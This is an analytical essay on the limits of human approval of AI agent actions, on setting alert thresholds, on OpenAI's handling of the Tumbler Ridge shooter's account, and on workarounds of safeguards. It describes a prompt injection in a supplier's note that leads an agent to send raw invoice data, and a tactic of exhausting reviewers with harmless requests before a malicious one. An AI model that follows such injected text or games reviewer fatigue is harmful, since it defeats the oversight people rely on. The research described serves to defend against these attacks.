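Users can avoid some approval requests by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people would protect themselves better this way. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

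One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the user. The third group began by writing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules let through the most overreaching actions, an average of 4.2 out of seven, compared with 2.8 in the group that decided everything and 3.2 in the group with the model. Only the difference between 4.2 and 2.8 remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules settled few decisions in advance, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", and they mostly said yes when the requests came. Of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out under these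 rules, users had approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier told Yan the assistant should never take. "Ask" rules brought up 56 such actions that were overreaching, and participants approved 24 of them. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping anything useful, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The rule-writers felt about as much in control as everyone else. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between yes and no.

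Approval fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason. Participants took about 11 minutes on average, and the requests described each action in plain language. The rule-writers also saw only 10.9 requests on average, while the people who decided everything saw 18. The experiment cannot show why, but people may find it hard to refuse an offer of help when it arrives, or those who have asked to be consulted may feel that they have already taken care.

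No real money or data was at stake, and Yan decided which actions counted as overreach. All 31 rule-writers who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, but they may have wanted the call. That explanation is less plausible for the request to read private messages, which was approved by 74% of the rule-writers who saw it, compared with 35% in the group that decided everything. Part of that gap arises because the people most opposed had chosen "never" and so did not see the request.

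### Asking too often and too rarely

If attention is limited, each harmless request uses some of it up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of the consequences. An automatic guard scores each of an agent's proposed actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through and refers the others to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they have handled a certain number of requests, C, which is their capacity. After that, their reliability drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If ℓ is the number of requests handled so far, reliability is

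r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. A guard that refers too few actions lets dangerous ones through without review, while one that refers too many wears the reviewer out before a dangerous one arrives. Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions, chosen to include many hard cases.

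| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three reviewers, referring every action is worse than referring about two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In a second simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that refers 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that refers 26%, the reviewer doesn't start to tire until after about 100 harmless actions.

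Turan's study had no human participants. Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption, and the existence of a safest rate below 100% follows from it. The curve probably overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. It is also unclear what the guard should look for. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, from pragmatic to strict, the three agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

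The guard in the model can allow an action or refer it to a human reviewer, but it cannot refuse it. If the guard could refuse actions, stopping the blatantly dangerous ones would no longer depend on a tired reviewer. The operator could then save the reviewer's attention for cases where the machine is unsure or where only the user knows what they meant.

### Losing the skill to say no

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent erodes the skills the job requires. A night's sleep may cure fatigue, but it won't restore those skills. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare moment when the machine fails. For example, a clerk who used to file clients' records by hand knows that two documents with the same name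 can be different, but a successor who has only approved an agent's proposals may not know this.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking long use of automation to weaker vigilance and critical thinking. They also cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and much of the research comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks such as essay writing. People who approve agents' actions plausibly lose vigilance and critical thinking too, but how much is uncertain.

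Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise during a multi-step plan.

Careless approvals may also affect the agents. If developers count approval as success when they train an agent, it could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, which may reflect only tiredness or a deadline.

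Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between developers and operators. Developers can group related actions for review, or have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Operators can rotate staff, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

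### Which changes have evidence behind them

Telling reviewers what an action will do has the most direct experimental support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

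Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and showed different groups different amounts of information. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps cut it to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts around a plain statement of the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, cut it to 24.2%.

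Most of the improvement therefore came from showing people the evidence. The further gain from the plain statement may be due to chance, since the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the full display about doubled the typical decision time, from 16 seconds to 33, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests. Half the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which also gave them more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one such request a week.

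The evidence for sending people fewer requests is mostly indirect. Anthropic's results by session length and Turan's model both support doing so, but in Yan's experiment, the groups that saw fewer requests did not refuse a larger share of the overreaching ones. Cutting requests certainly saves people time, but whether they read the rest more carefully probably depends on how many remain and what those requests show. One way to cut requests is to let one approval cover similar actions within a fixed boundary. *Options, Not Clicks* found that this reduced unnecessary prompts without giving the agent unlimited permission.

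Reviewing whole plans looks promising because Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. In an international report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include plan review among the tools that operators can combine. But engineers using another coding system, HULA, approved 82% of its plans, and *Waypoint* (2026), which discusses HULA, points out that approving a plan does not show how carefully anyone read it. The agent may also depart from the plan later. Checkpoints along the way could help, and the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (Salerno and colleagues, 2025) preferred them to a single check at the end. A test with planted dangers would show whether people who review plans catch more of the dangers or only object more to the agent's approach.

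Salerno and colleagues also recommend that requests show whether and how an action can be undone. The practitioners they interviewed already considered this when they could. The recommendation is based on these interviews, not on a trial.

### The clerk and the designer

Suppose the clerk's 180th approval of the day is a deletion that destroys a client's records. Both the clerk and the process's designer can be causes of the loss. A shorter queue might not have prevented it, since Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Withholding the permission to delete would have prevented it whatever the clerk did. The designer is therefore responsible more for letting one click authorize an irreversible action than for tiring the clerk.

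The designer can also know more than the clerk, who sees one request at a time, each much like the last. The designer can see the number of requests, the approval rate and the time spent on each, and can work out beforehand whether the job is possible. Requests typically took 33 seconds each with Hossain and colleagues' full display, and at that rate 200 take almost two hours. If the firm allows the clerk half an hour, that leaves nine seconds for each. The manager who set that schedule may not have foreseen this particular deletion, but could easily have foreseen that the clerk would stop reading the requests.

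Bengio and colleagues make developers responsible for building the interface and a way for an agent to pause, and operators responsible for deciding when a person must step in, based on the risk and whether the action is reversible. At the accounting firm, the developer would be responsible for a screen that showed only a folder's name and size, and the firm for sending the clerk 200 such screens a day. Now that Anthropic has published its results, neither can easily claim to have believed that a person would catch most dangerous requests. A firm may still need a human check to satisfy the law, but it is also responsible for finding out whether the check works.

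The clerk is more to blame when requests are few, the screen is clear and there is time to read. Yan's participants were in roughly that position. If the assistant had been real, those who let it read private messages after saying it never should could not have blamed a long queue or an obscure command. People who run an agent for their own work often set up the requests and answer them, so they cannot blame a manager.

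A clerk usually can't shorten the queue, but can report that it is too long to read. A clerk who knows it is too long and tells nobody shares the blame for the next bad approval. If the clerk reports it and the manager changes nothing, the manager bears most of the blame.

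## Setting the threshold for action

The accounts clerk sees only the payments that the agent refers. The agent handles the rest under the manager's hundred-dollar threshold, which can lead to two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the system acts on something harmless, for example by holding up a genuine invoice. In a miss, it fails to act on something harmful, for example by paying a forged invoice. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the firm would have to get better at telling forged invoices from genuine ones.

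How many of each she should accept depends on how bad each one is, which is a value judgement. Her threshold is that judgement expressed as a number, even if she never thought of it that way.

### From costs to a number

Suppose the firm buys software that estimates the probability, p, that an invoice is forged. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FA and the cost of a miss C_miss. If the firm holds the invoice, it bears the cost of a false alarm only if the invoice is genuine, so the expected cost of holding it is (1 − p) × C_FA. If the firm pays, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Holding is the cheaper choice when

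p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If holding up a genuine invoice costs $20 in staff time and late fees, and paying a forged one costs $1,980, the threshold is 20/(20 + 1,980), or 1%, and the firm should hold any invoice more likely than that to be forged. If paying the forged invoice would cost only $180, the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. The firm should therefore hold large bills on weaker suspicion than small ones, and a dollar limit is a rough way to do that.

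The calculation also works backwards. Anyone who picks a threshold has implied how bad they think a miss is, compared with a false alarm.

| Act when the probability of harm exceeds | How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad |
| 10% | 9 times as bad |
| 50% | Equally bad |
| 91% | One-tenth as bad |

The last row roughly matches a principle of criminal law. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Two managers could agree on every fact about the firm's invoices and still choose different rows, because one cares more about suppliers who get paid late. Better data would improve their estimates of p but couldn't settle that disagreement.

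The formula assumes that acting on a real threat always prevents the harm and that the probabilities are accurate. Both assumptions often fail. If holding a forged invoice saves the money only half the time, the benefit of holding it halves, and the threshold in the first example rises from 1% to about 2%. If 5% of the invoices that the software scores at 1% turn out to be forged, the manager is running a much bigger risk than she intended.

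A third assumption is that whoever sets the threshold considers the harm to everyone affected. With safety systems, the operator usually bears much of the burden of false alarms, such as annoyed customers and wasted staff time, while misses may harm strangers. An operator that considers only its own losses will set the threshold too high. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they delayed a test car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

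### When almost everyone is harmless

False alarms are hardest to avoid when the harm is rare. Suppose a company screens a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning violence. Its software detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 accounts. It therefore produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of alerts are real. A manager who hears that the software "catches 90% of threats" could easily assume that a flagged user is 90% likely to be dangerous.

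The company can make the software stricter or looser. The next table adds two invented settings to the one above. The last three columns give the total harm from errors, counting each false alarm as 1, under three assumptions about how bad a miss is.

| Setting | Real threats flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
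|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 100 | 33% | 150 | 5,050 | 500,100 |
| Middle | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 1,010 | 1,990 | 101,000 |
| Loose | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,001 | 10,099 | 20,000 |

Each of the three settings is best on one of these views. The engineers who built the software can fill in the first four columns, but they have no special authority to decide which of the last three to use.

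A manager deciding whether to loosen the setting needs to know what share of the extra alerts would be real, because the share for all alerts can mislead. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 9 real threats and about 9,000 false alarms, so only one in a thousand of the extra alerts is real. That is far below the threshold of a manager who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, who should act on any risk above 1%. The loose setting might still look just about acceptable to that manager, because about 1% of all its alerts are real.

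### Why people apply a second threshold

How the company should respond to an alert that has an 8% chance of being real depends on how much harm each possible action would do if the alert were false. Having an employee read the conversation takes a few minutes and intrudes on the user's privacy. A ban takes away the user's account, though the user may be able to appeal. A needless visit from the police can do much more harm. Each action therefore needs its own threshold, with a low one for sending an account to a reviewer and a higher one for calling the police.

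OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss the alert, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

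Human reviewers can make the alerts far more reliable, but they can also dismiss real threats. If reviewers in the example pass on 80 of the 90 real threats and 50 of the 1,000 harmless accounts, 62% of the cases they pass on are real. However, they dismiss the other 10 real threats, and the software had already missed 10 more, so the two stages together miss 20 of the 100 real threats. Reviewers also see about eleven harmless accounts for every real threat, which can make them inattentive in the same way as a long queue of harmless approval requests.

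The police threshold, "imminent and credible", has no number in it, but applying it still involves a value judgement. A reviewer who thinks there is a 5% chance that a user will attack someone must still decide whether 5% is enough. Two reviewers can agree about the danger and disagree about whether it meets the threshold. Sometimes the policy rules out a referral however high the probability. OpenAI's earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

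### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) put the number of wounded at 27. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT and considered reporting her to the police.

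Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the outline of what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered banning it and referring it to the police. The company banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. AP (2026) reported the threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

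Other details come from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. The Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to *Would open communication from Open AI have helped prevent this tragedy?* in the local paper Tumbler RidgeLines. Some employees took them as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company to tell the RCMP. About a dozen employees debated this, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, which summarises the same reporting.

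She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

Banning a user can also make it harder to tell when a threat becomes imminent. Waiting for a danger to become imminent makes sense if somebody will notice when it does. By closing the account, OpenAI gave up its main way of watching this user, unless its system for detecting repeat offenders worked, so evidence that met the threshold could appear after the company had stopped looking at her.

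OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referrals. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine them. The criteria now allow for a user who may be about to commit violence but hasn't discussed the target, means and timing in a conversation. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria if it discovered that account today.

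OpenAI gave "imminent and credible" as its standard in the days after the shooting and again in April 2026, so it lowered its threshold mainly by changing what counts as meeting that standard. A regulator or customer who compared only the headline wording would have seen almost no difference.

O'Leary gave no exact date for the change, but "several months" before her letter of 26 February suggests that at least some of the work came before the attack. The letter does not mention applying the new criteria to accounts already banned. Whoever lowers a threshold also has to decide whether to review old cases. If OpenAI had reassessed its recent bans for violence, it might have referred this account before February.

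### What the lawsuits allege

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker gravely injured, first sued in British Columbia. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of long-range planning for a mass casualty event (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*). Families of seven victims then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in April, and 30 people who were at the school filed further suits there on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for those suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

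The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They allege that its investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, and that managers overruled them. OpenAI disputes this version of its decision-making. If the investigators did reach that conclusion, they thought the user's account met at least half of the company's standard.

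British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes its claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel notes that nobody has proved or tested the allegations in court.

OpenAI tried to keep the attacker's conversations secret, but on 3 December a federal judge ordered the release of most of the material. The judge found that the company had shown no compelling reason for a blanket seal, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The complaints made public on 8 December quote passages the plaintiffs chose from those conversations.

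*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an exchange from spring 2025, before the ban, in which Van Rootselaar allegedly told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that dark thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, but hadn't. It isn't clear whether the June reviewers read this exchange, but if they did, it would count against their decision.

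Much of the most alarming material came later. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that between June 2025 and February 2026 the shooter asked more than 100 questions about explosives and about modifying her guns. They also allege that ChatGPT wrote scenes closely resembling the eventual attack, and that OpenAI flagged none of these conversations for the police. What she wrote after the ban bears on whether OpenAI's automated systems should have detected her second account, but it cannot show that the reviewers misjudged what they saw in June.

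OpenAI first argued in court in September that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, as reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). In a further motion to dismiss, which became public in December, OpenAI denies that it had any legal duty to tell the police.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also denies that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. According to the company, she complained about the newer versions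 and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. NPR adds that the motion cites users' First Amendment right to receive information and ideas.

The refusals are evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked. But if many of the refused requests concerned violence, they were also warning signs that a detection system could have counted.

The motion does not settle whether OpenAI's threshold was good, because a company can set a poor threshold without breaking any legal duty. In a letter to the town in the spring, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

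### The case for a high bar

Eight deaths are far worse than a needless police visit, so the formula seems to favor a low threshold for referral. If a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 needless visits, OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of carrying out an attack, which would probably include every account its software flags. To defend a higher threshold, OpenAI has to identify harms that this comparison leaves out.

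Privacy is one consideration. People tell ChatGPT about violence for many reasons, including fear, anger and an interest in writing fiction, and a referral exposes those conversations to the police. If users come to believe that the company will report them, some who have violent thoughts and want help may stop discussing those thoughts or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Nobody knows how many would do so, but they could include people whom ChatGPT would have directed to help.

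A police visit can also do serious harm to someone who was never dangerous. According to Tumbler RidgeLines, OpenAI told reporters that such a visit can distress a young person and their family. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is right, because officers who have heard that a teenager is describing gun violence may arrive armed and expecting trouble.

Referrals also take up police time. If the company in the earlier example referred every alert, and officers spent four hours on each, the 1,090 referrals would take up 545 eight-hour shifts. According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. At the same error rate, screening 500 million accounts would produce about 500,000 false alarms. Officers who receive that many would soon skim them, and might overlook a strong warning among the weak ones. In the formula, the harm from a false alarm is fixed,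 but here it rises with the number of referrals.

This is a good argument against referring every automated alert, but a much weaker one against referring the few cases that remain after human review. OpenAI reserves its deeper investigations for what it calls "a limited subset of cases". If a dozen employees debated an account, it was probably not one of thousands like it that week. Referring every account that staff seriously disagreed about might add little to the police's workload.

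Privacy and the risk of a wrongful visit still matter in those few cases. Some people would refuse to weigh the harms at all, because they think everyone has a right not to be reported to the police without strong grounds. Blackstone's principle rests on a similar idea, but he was writing about punishment, and a referral only passes on information. The police must still meet their own legal standards before they search a home or arrest anyone.

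The police may also know things that the company doesn't. NPR reports that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI had no obvious way of knowing this. An account that looked like a 2% risk to a reviewer at the company might have looked like a 20% risk to an officer who knew about the guns. The threshold for sharing a warning should therefore be lower than the threshold for acting on it.

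The same history makes it less certain that a call would have prevented the attack, since the police had intervened before and the danger had returned. But even if a referral had only a one in four chance of stopping an attack, the threshold in the example would rise only from 0.01% to 0.04%. Doubts about what the police would have done matter much more to whether OpenAI's silence caused the deaths than to whether it should have called.

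If the lawsuits succeed, AI companies will pay more for their misses and will have a reason to lower their thresholds. They could lower them too far, because a company that has to pay for every miss but never for a needless referral would be tempted to report almost anyone. The B.C. government (2026) has instead called for Canada to set clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies.

### Judging the decision without the outcome

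Everyone who reads about the case now knows which account belonged to a killer. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how an episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Descriptions of gun violence over several days look like an obvious warning today, but the reviewers had to assess them alongside similar descriptions from people who never hurt anyone.

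A fairer way to judge the decision is to ask what OpenAI should have done about all the accounts that looked like this one in June 2025. If one such user in 500 goes on to attack people, referring them all means 499 needless referrals for each attacker. Many people, though not all, would accept that. Referring them all would be harder to defend if the rate were one in 100,000. O'Leary's letter gives no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell which situation the company was in.

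By Chockler and Halpern's measure, a reviewer who put the risk at one in 500 would have a low degree of blame for the deaths, even if a referral would certainly have prevented them. That excuses the reviewer only if the estimate was reasonable.

The confirmed facts alone do not clearly show that the reviewers misapplied their standard, because it required imminent danger and the attack was eight months away. The decision would be much harder to defend if evidence proved that OpenAI's own investigators had identified a credible threat to real people, since the company would then have known of the danger at the time.

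OpenAI's other decisions are easier to criticise without hindsight. People who plan violence don't always tell a chatbot the target, method and date, and the company could have seen that in June 2025. Its later criteria account for this, and if OpenAI adopted them before February, it didn't need the shooting to learn this. OpenAI had also foreseen that banned users would return, since it had built a system to catch them. It could have tested that system by having staff open new accounts after a ban.

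OpenAI should also have given weight to the reported disagreement among its employees. When a dozen people cannot agree whether a case meets the standard, it is probably close to the threshold, where more information is most useful. The formula considers only whether to act or not, but a company also has less drastic options that don't send police to anyone's door. OpenAI could have consulted an outside specialist in assessing threats, or made a particular effort to find any new account that this user opened.

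Reviewers are responsible for reading the conversations carefully and applying the standard honestly, while the people who wrote the standard are responsible for whether it is a good one. If an account doesn't meet the standard, a reviewer who declines to refer it has applied the standard correctly, even if the standard is bad. The people who wrote it could have tested it against what past attackers wrote before their attacks and counted how many it would have missed, which reviewers working through a queue of flagged accounts were not in a position to do.

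The manager at the accounting firm has the same duty on a smaller scale. She can't be expected to foresee the forged invoice for ninety-five dollars, but she should know that forgers may keep their bills under a hundred. She should be able to explain how she weighed late payments against fraud, and she should check a sample of the bills below her threshold to see what it misses. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to "periodically assessing the thresholds" that its automated systems use to detect potential violence, which the company could have committed to before anyone died.

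## Working around safeguards that slow people down

A threshold that catches more forged invoices also holds up more genuine ones, and staff who need to pay a supplier will look for a way round it. Suppose the accounting firm's system holds the first payment to any new supplier until a partner has checked the bank details, which takes two days. An "urgent" button skips the check. One Friday an electrician won't restore the power without payment, so the clerk presses the button, and the electrician turns out to be genuine. The next month the clerk presses it for a courier and then for a caterer. By the end of the year the firm pays most new suppliers this way, and a clerk who joins in January learns to press the button as normal procedure.

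The button has become a workaround, an unofficial or overused route that people take around a safeguard because it slows them down. Nobody at the firm decided to stop checking bank details. Each use seemed reasonable, partly because the earlier ones had done no harm, but a clean record is weak evidence about a rare danger. If one new supplier in 500 is fraudulent, the firm could pay 100 of them unchecked and have about an 82% chance of encountering no fraud. If 3% were fraudulent, the chance would still be about 5%. A hundred safe payments therefore make a risk much above 3% unlikely, but they don't show whether the risk is one in 500 or one in 50,000.

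### Vaughan and Rasmussen on drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of change the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had found unexpected damage to these seals after earlier flights. They investigated, found reasons to think the damage tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged later damage by a standard that already allowed for some damage.

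In Vaughan's account, only outsiders would have called this deviance. The engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures for reviewing risk and believed they were doing their jobs properly. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Her term describes a group whose shared idea of what is normal has changed, so it doesn't fit a clerk who presses the button knowing it is for emergencies and hoping nobody will notice.

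In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as having three limits. Beyond one the organisation goes broke, beyond another the staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and they tend to keep the cheaper and easier ones. Managers can see when a budget is overspent and staff can feel when they are tired, but often nobody can tell how close an accident is.

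Several safeguards together can hide this drift, because skipping one usually has no visible effect while the others hold. The clerk may skip the check on bank details, expecting the bank to query anything odd, while the bank assumes the firm has checked. Rasmussen thought campaigns against individual errors would achieve little, because the same pressures would soon produce new shortcuts. He preferred to make the limits of safe work visible and help people learn to cope near them.

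After a loss at the accounting firm, an investigator using Vaughan's account would ask what the clerks had come to regard as normal, while one using Rasmussen's would ask about deadlines and staffing. Both accounts are easier to apply once something has gone wrong. Before that, a workaround may look like, and sometimes is, a sensible response to a badly designed safeguard.

### The override at Vanderbilt

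Charlene Murphey, who was 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in her brain. Her condition improved, and two days later she went for a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor prescribed Versed, a sedative. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, instead gave her vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. Murphey died the next day.

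Vaught had taken the drug from an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised store that normally releases a drug after a pharmacist reviews the order. In an emergency, a nurse can override the cabinet and skip the review. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report on the hospital, gives the times. The order for Versed entered the system at 2:47 pm, and the pharmacy verified it two minutes later. Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet, but it listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam, so she didn't find it. She used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, typed "VE" again and picked the first result. She took out the vecuronium at 2:59, and the call for an emergency team came at 3:29.

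The pharmacy had already cleared the sedative when Vaught overrode the cabinet. Waiting would not have helped her, because she only needed the drug's generic name. In a hospital where nurses rarely used the override, she might have phoned the pharmacy when she could not find the drug.

Vaught told the Tennessee Board of Nursing in 2021 that "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry* reports that she testified that an overhaul of the hospital's electronic records was causing delays at the cabinets, and that Vanderbilt was telling nurses to use overrides to get around the delays. She said nurses couldn't get even a bag of fluids without an override, and that Murphey's care had required at least 20 in three days.

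Other witnesses supported part of this at her trial in March 2022. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse and prosecution witness, testified that all the hospital's nurses had faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them (KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*). But Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety officer, testified that the hospital had resolved the technical problems weeks before the error (KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022)). If Bosen was right, nurses may have kept up the habit of overriding after the delays that started it had ended.

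### What the nurse missed

The prosecution presented the override as the central reckless act, but it also relied on what Vaught did next. She overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups about the drug, according to court documents. Versed is a liquid, whereas vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid. The vial's cap read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but never saw the front or the top, according to NewsChannel 5's *TBI report on nurse killing patient*. After the injection she did not stay to watch for a bad reaction.

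Vaught admitted the error as soon as she learned of it. She later said that she had become "complacent" and that a trainee had distracted her. *Homicide trial for ex-nurse's medication error goes to jury* (Loller, 2022) reported that prosecutors used her own words in their closing argument. She had told an investigator that she should have called the pharmacy and "shouldn't have overridden, because it wasn't an emergency." The cabinet had displayed a red box stating that overrides were for urgent orders. It had also prompted her to enter a reason, and she could not remember what she had entered. Such a prompt may do little to slow down people who override every day.

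In AAFS's *The Nurse Rodonda Vought Case*, a hospital investigator defends the prosecution, arguing that such accidents are uncommon and that patients can expect a nurse to tell a paralysing drug from a sedative after at least five warnings. This argument is hard to answer, because delays at the cabinets could explain why the nurse used the override but not why she didn't read the name on the vial, which would have taken a second or two.

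The defence called it an honest mistake and questioned whether the drug had killed Murphey. A Vanderbilt neurologist testified that Murphey's brain injury could have caused the death on its own. The medical examiner attributed the death to vecuronium but couldn't verify how much she had received.

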